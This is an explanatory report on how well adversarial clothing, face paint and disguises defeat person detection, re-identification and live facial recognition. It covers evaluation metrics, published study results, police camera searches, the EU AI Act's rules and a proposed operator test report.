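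Face recognition often has its own detector. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, describe how the software finds a face, aligns it, converts its features into numbers and compares them with stored faces. If the software searches the whole image for faces, it doesn't need a person box, so an adversarial shirt may not affect it.

Other systems may search for faces only inside person boxes, perhaps to save computing time. If such a system misses a person, it also misses their face, at least in that frame. Testers therefore need to know whether the system looks for people or faces first. In the Mozilla Foundation's camera test, by contrast, the glasses stopped a phone's face recognition but not the camera's human alert.

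Re-identification, which matches people by whole-body appearance, usually needs a detector to draw a box around each person first. FairMOT, one of the trackers Lin and colleagues tested, takes a person's appearance features from the point where its detector locates the centre of their body. If the detector misses the person in a frame, there are no features from that frame to compare.

A re-identification system may need only one useful image from each camera. When filmed, the weaker version of Zhou and colleagues' outfit had an average miss rate of 71%, yet the detector found the wearer at least once in 46 of 48 clips. The system would therefore have had at least one image of the wearer from nearly every clip, although some of those images may have been poorly cropped or taken from a bad angle.

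The clothing might help the system once it has an image of the wearer. A conspicuous outfit is easier to recognise on a second camera than a plain grey coat, as long as the wearer doesn't change clothes. A test would be needed to determine whether this outweighs any disruption caused by the pattern.

Researchers could film people on two cameras in adversarial and ordinary clothes. They could run the re-identification software first with boxes drawn by hand, then with the detector's boxes. The first result would show how the clothes affect matching, and the difference between the two would show how much missed detections add to that effect.

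### False matches and false non-matches

Identification software gives each pair of images a similarity score and accepts them as the same person if the score is above a match threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A false match occurs when it accepts images of two different people. A false non-match occurs when it rejects two images of the same person. The rates have different denominators:

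False match rate = accepted pairs of different people / all compared pairs of different people

False non-match rate = rejected pairs of the same person / all compared pairs of the same person

The attack success rate (ASR) counts frames in which a detector fails to find someone. It involves no comparison of identities, so it doesn't measure false matches or false non-matches. A false non-match may help the wearer avoid identification, while a false match can cause trouble for someone else. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

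Live facial recognition compares each passer-by with a watchlist, so evaluators often count searches or walks instead of pairs. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of walks by people on the watchlist that lead to a correct match. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of walks by people not on the watchlist that lead to a match.

Suppose someone on the watchlist walks past the camera ten times. The software finds their face on eight walks and recognises it on six of those. If it makes one comparison with their stored image on each of the eight walks, the false non-match rate is 2/8, or 25%. The TPIR is 6/10, or 60%, because it also includes the two walks on which the software found no face. A garment that hides the face could therefore sharply reduce the TPIR without changing the false non-match rate.

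Identification accuracy can look much higher when it leaves out clips with no recorded face. Petrelli and colleagues report an accuracy of 33% for 22 white participants wearing one patterned snood, a tube-shaped scarf, but the software recorded only six faces in all 22 clips. If every clip counted, accuracy could be at most 6/22, or 27%, so the 33% must leave out clips with no recorded face. At most six clips had a recorded face, and 33% of six is two, so the software identified at most two of the 22 participants, or 9%.

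### Face paint and other disguises

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested face paint rather than clothing. The researchers painted simple patterns on 20 people's faces and took 1,120 still photographs of them in five poses at two distances. They tested ten face-recognition models with no paint, a random pattern and two optimised patterns, one of which used a restricted range of colours.

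| Face paint | Average accuracy, real faces | Average accuracy, simulated paint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99% or more |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| Optimised, restricted colours | 82.8% | 69.3% |
| Optimised, any colours | 80.2% | 26.2% |

The strongest pattern lowered accuracy on real faces by about 19 points, about 5 of which also occurred with the random pattern. The effect varied widely between models, with accuracy ranging from 48.7% to 97.2%. If accuracy counts only pairs of photographs of the same person, the average of 80.2% corresponds to a false non-match rate of about 20%.

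The simulation ranked the three patterns correctly but exaggerated the effect of the strongest one. Its advantage over the restricted pattern fell from 43 points in the simulation to less than 3 on real faces. Differences between the photographs may explain some of this drop, because the simulation added paint to pictures from a public dataset, while the real photographs were sharp and evenly lit. The random pattern also had less effect on the real faces.

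Borsukiewicz and colleagues set each model's match threshold using unpainted photographs taken on the same day, which makes recognition easier than it would be in a street. A system with a stricter threshold might reject more painted faces. Several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones, though the study doesn't report how many tried. However, a test of separate photographs doesn't account for the many chances a video camera gets to capture a usable view.

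In their main test, Petrelli and colleagues filmed 39 people walking towards a camera, once each without a disguise and ten times with one, giving 429 clips. The disguises included patterned snoods, goggles, glasses and hats with lights, some of which they tested both on and off. They sampled two frames per second, and the software assigned each clip the identity it recognised most often.

They tried 54 combinations of face detector, recognition model and distance measure. The table gives the best accuracy that any combination achieved in each condition:

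| Condition | White participants (22) | Brown participants (9) | Black participants (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 100% | 89% | 88% |
| Hat with lights on | 55% | 78% | 75% |
| Goggles | 40% | 44% | 43% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 33% | 25% |

The researchers chose the best combination separately for each condition, which a working system couldn't do. They say a single combination would probably be less accurate across the different disguises. The number of faces recorded also varied widely. For the snood with blobs, the software recorded six faces in the 22 clips of white participants and 188 in the nine clips of brown participants, although both results used the same face detector. The recognition models, distance measures and participants all differed, so it would be risky to assume that the snood hides a face from every system.

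The study had no plain snood as a control, so it doesn't separate the effect of a snood's pattern from the effect of covering the face. The items tested also came from designers' ideas for avoiding recognition and were not optimised against a model, so the results are not evidence about adversarial clothing in that narrower sense.

The groups are too small to support some of the comparisons. Petrelli and colleagues say that the lighted hat made white participants harder to recognise but had the opposite effect on black participants. In their table, however, the best accuracy for black participants fell from 88% with the lights off to 75% with them on. That group had eight people, so the difference is one person.

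An earlier trial with 14 participants shows why a disguise test needs a control at every camera position. When participants wore no disguise, both recognition models identified everyone at an access gate, where the camera faced them, but did much worse in a hall with a high camera and in a corridor with uneven lighting. The difficult view would therefore account for some of the failures to identify disguised people in the hall and corridor.

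### Official tests of live facial recognition

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is a much larger test. It used video from 2022, when 401 recruited people walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Most walked through about ten times and had a badge scanned each time, for a total of 3,988 walks. The scans let the evaluators count walks on which the software never found a face.

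The software searched a watchlist of about 180,000 images. For each appearance, it recorded the highest-scoring match, so one clear view could be enough to identify someone. These were the results at four match thresholds:

| Match threshold | TPIR | FPIR | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |

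At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software failed to identify people on about 11% of walks even without adversarial clothing. A test that counted every failure as an adversarial shirt's success would therefore show a success rate of about 11% for a shirt that had no effect.

The laboratory expects the FPIR to fall in proportion to the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 55, a list of 18,000 images would give a false alert for about one person in 5,700, or about six in a crowd of 35,000. But this estimate is uncertain, because the seven false alerts came from only three people. The measured rate of 0.17% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points.

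Repeated walks by the same person are correlated, like neighbouring video frames, so each adds less information than a walk by someone new. The TPIR from the test's 3,988 walks has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, about what 1,200 independent walks would have given.

At a threshold of 50, the FPIR was 1.71% for black participants, 0.20% for Asian participants and zero for white participants, a statistically significant difference. At 55 the difference was not significant, but the laboratory notes that there were too few false alerts to reveal one. The result therefore doesn't show that the higher threshold removes the difference.

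Recognition also varied by place and day. At a threshold of 55, the average TPIR was 84.2% at one Oxford Street deployment and 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus. Researchers who filmed adversarial clothing at the first and ordinary clothes at the second could find a difference of 9 percentage points even if the clothing had no effect. Some of that gap may be due to the different participants at each deployment.

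Participants could wear hats and sunglasses, and several did because the days were sunny. The published results don't give separate rates for those participants, and the test didn't include adversarial clothing. The evaluators told participants to walk normally and not look down at their phones. They acknowledged that some passers-by hide their faces, deliberately or by accident, but focused on the faces the system processed. The 89% is therefore a good baseline for cooperative walkers, but it isn't an estimate for people trying to avoid recognition.

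The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large comparisons of commercial face-recognition software on stored images. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that two British police forces already knew from NIST's work that their algorithm performed well, and worked with the National Physical Laboratory to find out how it performed in operational settings. Tests on stored images are useful for choosing software, but they don't measure the effects of camera position, crowds and movement in a real deployment.

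Even two tests by the same laboratory may not be interchangeable. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports a campaign group's complaint that Essex Police had justified a match threshold of 0.6 using a test of NEC's software. The force was using Corsight's software, and companies can calculate similarity scores differently, so the same threshold may produce different error rates on the two systems.

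The 2022 walks are a good model for testing adversarial clothing. Each participant could do five walks in an adversarial shirt and five in an ordinary patterned one, in random order. Researchers could run the same video through a person detector, a tracker, re-identification software and a face-recognition system. The badge scans would show when each person was present even if none of the software found them.

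## What the gaps in testing mean for surveillance and identification systems

The harm from a missed detection depends on what the camera is for. Clothing that hides an intruder for nine seconds has still failed if the intruder then sets off an alarm, but a worker who goes undetected for one second beside a moving machine could be injured. Operators and wearers therefore need test scores that match their own situation.

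### Four uses and the errors that matter

| Use | Error that matters most | Who bears it | Score that measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion alarm | No alert during a whole intrusion | The owner and anyone inside | Share of walks with no alert, reported with false alarms per day |
| People counting | A count that is too low on average | The venue, and visitors if the count limits crowding | Average difference between the count and the true number |
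| Search of stored footage | Missing the right person or returning the wrong one | Victims of crime, or the person wrongly returned | Share of appearances found, and wrong results per search |
| Safety system near machinery | A gap in detection just before someone reaches the machine | The worker | Share of approaches in which the machine stops in time |

A high attack success rate can greatly overstate the risk to an intrusion alarm that needs only one detection to go off. The risk also depends on what share of intruders wear adversarial clothing, which the tests don't measure. Suppose one intruder in 100 wears an outfit that gets past the alarm 40% of the time, which is about how often the full design by Zhou and colleagues completely evaded detection in filmed tests. The clothing would then defeat the alarm in 0.4% of intrusions. For an ordinary warehouse, lowering the confidence threshold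 to catch those intruders might not be worth the extra false alarms. A bank has more reason to expect intruders who prepare, so it should assume that a larger share of them wear such clothing.

The ordinary ASR suits people counting, but adversarial clothing may be a minor source of error there. If a station hall holds 1,000 people and ten of them wear clothing with an ASR of 80%, the clothing lowers the count by 8. If the detector also misses 3% of people in ordinary clothes, the count falls by about 30 more, so the operator should correct that error first.

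A search of stored footage may need only one clear image to find someone, so wrong results are a bigger concern than a high ASR, especially when police act on them. In *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, Schneier discusses a writer who was arrested after cameras made by Flock, an American company, wrongly flagged his car as stolen. His plate read 34 10 DTM, but police had entered only 34 DTM. Flock replied that its system returns partial matches because police want them, and that it trains officers to check the result. A vague description of a person could cause the same problem. If a search of 500 cameras returned one wrong person for every ten cameras, investigators would have to rule out 50 innocent people.

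Near machinery, an attack with a low ASR can still put someone in serious danger. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a machine 2 metres away, and the machine takes half a second to stop. The person reaches it in 1.25 seconds, so the system has to detect them within 0.75 seconds, or about 22 frames at 30 frames per second. If they are in view for 20 seconds and the detector misses them in only 5% of frames, it misses them in 30 frames. If those frames are consecutive and fall at the start of the approach, the machine stops too late.

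Workers have no reason to hide from a safety system, so crouching, obstructions and unusual uniforms are more likely to cause failures than adversarial clothing. An optimised pattern is still a useful difficult test case, but it shouldn't replace tests with workers' usual clothes and postures.

### One figure for the operator and the wearer

The full design by Zhou and colleagues had an average miss rate of 86% on film, but it evaded detection for the whole clip in only 40% of clips. Treating the 86% as the chance that a wearer will pass unnoticed would lead operators to overestimate the threat and wearers to overestimate their protection.

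The difference is greater for someone who passes cameras regularly. Suppose a commuter passes the same camera twice a day for five days, with a 39.6% chance of complete evasion each time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of evading detection all ten times is about 1 in 10,000. The real chance is probably higher, because the camera and route stay the same.

Wearers also need to know which task a garment is meant to disrupt. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* says clothes by the Italian company Cap_able protect the wearer from every side when the whole body is in the frame, but cameras can still recognise someone when only their face is visible, as may happen with a doorbell camera. In Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, the face-recognition company NtechLab says its technology works despite such clothes. Both companies have products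 to sell, but their claims could both be true because they concern different tasks.

### Searching stored footage with newer software

A garment that works today can't stop someone from running different software on the recording next year. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (August 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that testing a garment gives no reason to trust that it will still work after a software update. He worries that people will mistakenly rely on such clothes. His argument is reasonable, but he gives no measurements.

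The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran five detectors on the same filmed clips. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average and Deformable DETR in 63%, so switching detectors can reveal a person the first one missed. But YOLOv8, which is newer than both, missed the wearer in 84% of frames, so a later search with a newer model will not necessarily do better.

The searcher still has an advantage, because they can combine results from several models. If another model found the wearer in about half of the clips where YOLOv3 never did, complete evasion would fall from 40% to about 20%, even if that model did worse on the other clips. The searcher could also lower the threshold, which would produce more false detections to check, or watch the video themselves, which would take more time.

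This risk depends on how long the operator keeps the footage. If a shop deletes its video after a day, later software has little to search. To measure the risk, researchers could store footage of the same people in adversarial and ordinary clothes, then run each new version of a camera company's software on it. The filmed clothing tests described earlier didn't do this.

### Police searches by clothing, and attention from people

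Some camera networks let police search for a person by typing a description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that American police departments have run at least hundreds of these searches, including one for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". Some searches included a person's race or signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* gives more examples that combine clothing with hair colour, tattoos or race. It explains that the search works on Flock's Condor cameras, which can also zoom in on people automatically.

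Police have also searched by behaviour. Corvin (2026) reports in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* that 1,200 logs record police using loitering labels to retrieve footage of people in cars and on foot. According to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*, Flock is also testing a tool that can reportedly search an area on a map using only a physical description. The company says the final product's capabilities may differ.

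These reports are good evidence that police use clothing to find people, and a distinctive garment gives police more to describe. The reports don't show whether adversarial clothing makes its wearer easier to find. A search tool that searches whole images might find someone in a brightly patterned jumper even if a person detector misses them, but one that searches only the detector's boxes may miss them too. An operator could check this by filming someone in the garment and then typing a description of it into the search tool.

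There is even less evidence on how much human attention adversarial clothing attracts. A writer for the Mozilla Foundation expected her Cap_able shirt to attract attention from people but not from AI. Nicole Scheller, who co-founded the clothing brand Urban Privacy, calls such fashion "so eye-catching" in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* and considers that an advantage because it raises awareness. Neither is a measurement. The amount of attention probably also varies by design, since a garment that resembles ordinary camouflage may attract less than one covered in bright shapes.

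A simple experiment could measure whether adversarial clothing makes people more noticeable to guards. Researchers could show guards footage of the same person walking through a crowd in an adversarial shirt, an ordinary patterned shirt or a plain one, with each guard watching only one version. They could then ask the guards to describe the people they remembered. Comparing the results for the two patterned shirts would show whether guards notice adversarial patterns in particular or any bright clothing.

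### The privacy case and the security case

Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, bases the privacy case on consent. The Week quotes her as saying that people can refuse cookies online but can't opt out of cameras in the physical world. In comments to Wired that Engadget reports, Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that open-ended search tools let officers go looking for crimes instead of investigating one that has already happened. He doesn't discuss clothing, but his warning gives another reason to want protection. Engadget also cites reports that officers have used Flock cameras to stalk former partners.

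The security case is that intruders can wear the same clothes as people who want privacy. Thys and colleagues warned in 2019 that an intruder could use their cardboard patch to get past surveillance cameras. Clothing that defeats cameras could also remove whatever benefit the cameras provide. Roebuck (2026), in *From missing children to homicide suspects*, reports that Flock has published more than 3,000 cases in which its technology helped police find suspects, vehicles or missing people. Engadget also quotes an anonymous serving police officer who was "slightly uncomfortable" with the way Flock's new tool finds witnesses, but said police "need to use every tool available".

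Flock's cases show that camera searches can help police, but they are weak evidence of how much adversarial clothing would reduce security. The company chose the cases, and the total doesn't show how many searches failed or how many of the crimes police would have solved anyway. Many of the cases probably depended on number plates, which a shirt doesn't affect.

The privacy case for adversarial clothing has a similar weakness. Didero gives a good reason to want an opt-out, but that doesn't mean a garment provides an effective one. According to the Mozilla Foundation, critics think the clothes do more to raise awareness than to change surveillance, since defeating a camera doesn't stop companies from collecting data online. Prices in its review ranged from $8 for a mask to $770 for a Cap_able garment, so if the clothes work, some people could afford this protection more easily than others.

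Both arguments become stronger if the clothing becomes more effective. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told The Guardian that truly effective clothing could "find itself banned", according to The Week. A ban would also affect people who wear the clothing as a protest, and would be hard to enforce if the pattern looked like ordinary camouflage.

### What European law requires

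The EU's AI Act applies most of its technical requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, their providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes between adversarial and natural causes of unexpected outputs. For a camera, a pattern designed to fool it would be an adversarial cause, while rain or a new viewing angle would be a natural one.

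Article 15 mentions adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but it doesn't mention physical attacks, clothing or printed patterns. An image of someone in an adversarial shirt seems to fit the description. However, the article requires measures against such inputs only "where appropriate", and it doesn't set a pass mark or a test method. It regulates the system, so it doesn't prohibit anyone from wearing the shirt.

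The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left this wording unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. For systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses (Annex III), the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) start on 2 August 2028. The four uses probably fit as follows:

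| Use | Likely position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion alarm that only detects people | Usually not high-risk | None |
| People counting | Usually not high-risk | None |
| Face search of stored footage | High-risk, as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety system in machinery | AI requirements to come through machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

Whether Annex III covers a system that only detects people can depend on the setting. For example, it covers systems that authorities use to detect people for border control.

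Many existing systems will remain exempt after December 2027. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. The duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, so operators should ask suppliers whether they would treat retraining as a significant change. Providers and users of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

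The 2026 amendments also clarify that a high-risk system can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products. This applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration under that law covers those requirements. A buyer worried about adversarial clothing should check whether the declaration covers adversarial examples.

**Machinery** is the most disputed of the four uses. The amendments moved it out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the European Commission now has to add corresponding requirements to machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as moving the protection rather than removing it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

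The digital-rights network EDRi is more critical. Its *AI Omnibus deal* calls the move a serious change and argues that harms from AI don't fit neatly into product-safety categories. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* says the change followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. If the Commission meets its deadline and carries over Article 15 in full, workers could end up with much the same protection. Otherwise, workers near machines will bear the risk.

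**Live identification** has separate limits, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act generally bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three narrow exceptions: searches for certain victims and missing people, serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

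The ban doesn't cover identification from recorded footage. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats this separately. The ban also doesn't prevent police from using a camera to detect or count people. A live search for someone in an orange vest probably falls outside the ban too, because a vest isn't a biometric characteristic. Someone who wears adversarial clothing to avoid being found could therefore still face lawful searches of stored video or searches by description.

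### A test report that an operator could require

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items on whether a provider has documented error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider might answer yes after testing one shirt on one afternoon. Operators can ask for more in a purchase contract, even if their system isn't high-risk:

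| The report should include | Failure that this addresses |
|---|---|
| Results for the installed software version, at the operator's own threshold, repeated after updates | Published tests used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and one pattern scored 79% on one detector and 14% on another |
| Whole walks, with the number that caused no alert and the longest gap in detection | One outfit evaded detection in 71% of frames but throughout only 4% of clips |
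| The same wearers repeating the walk in ordinary clothes and in a random pattern | In one filmed test, detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9% to 20% of frames |
| Footage from the site's own cameras, by day and night | In simulation, one design's ASR fell from 47% to 15% when the camera angle rose from 5 to 25 degrees |
| The number of wearers and clips, with the wearers' heights, builds and mobility aids | One filmed test used two men of similar height and age |
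| For any defence, a test with clothing optimised against it | One defence missed the wearer in 5.5% of frames in clothing made for an undefended detector, and 76.6% in clothing made to defeat it |
| Missed people and false alarms on ordinary footage, with and without the defence | One defence lowered average precision on ordinary photographs from 96% to 69% |
| Separate results for detection, tracking and identification | A pair of glasses stopped a phone's face recognition but not a camera's human alert |
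| The score and position of every person box in each frame | Two papers gave the same design 86% and 43% on Faster R-CNN, and readers can't determine why |

Most operators can't make clothing to defeat their own system's defence because they don't have access to the supplier's model. The supplier could give an independent laboratory that access, and the laboratory could report the results without publishing the pattern. A small shop doesn't need all of this for an ordinary alarm. It could reasonably start with 20 walks past its own camera, half in an adversarial shirt and half in an ordinary patterned one. For a machine that could injure someone, the operator should also require a measurement of how long the machine takes to stop after each person enters the danger zone.
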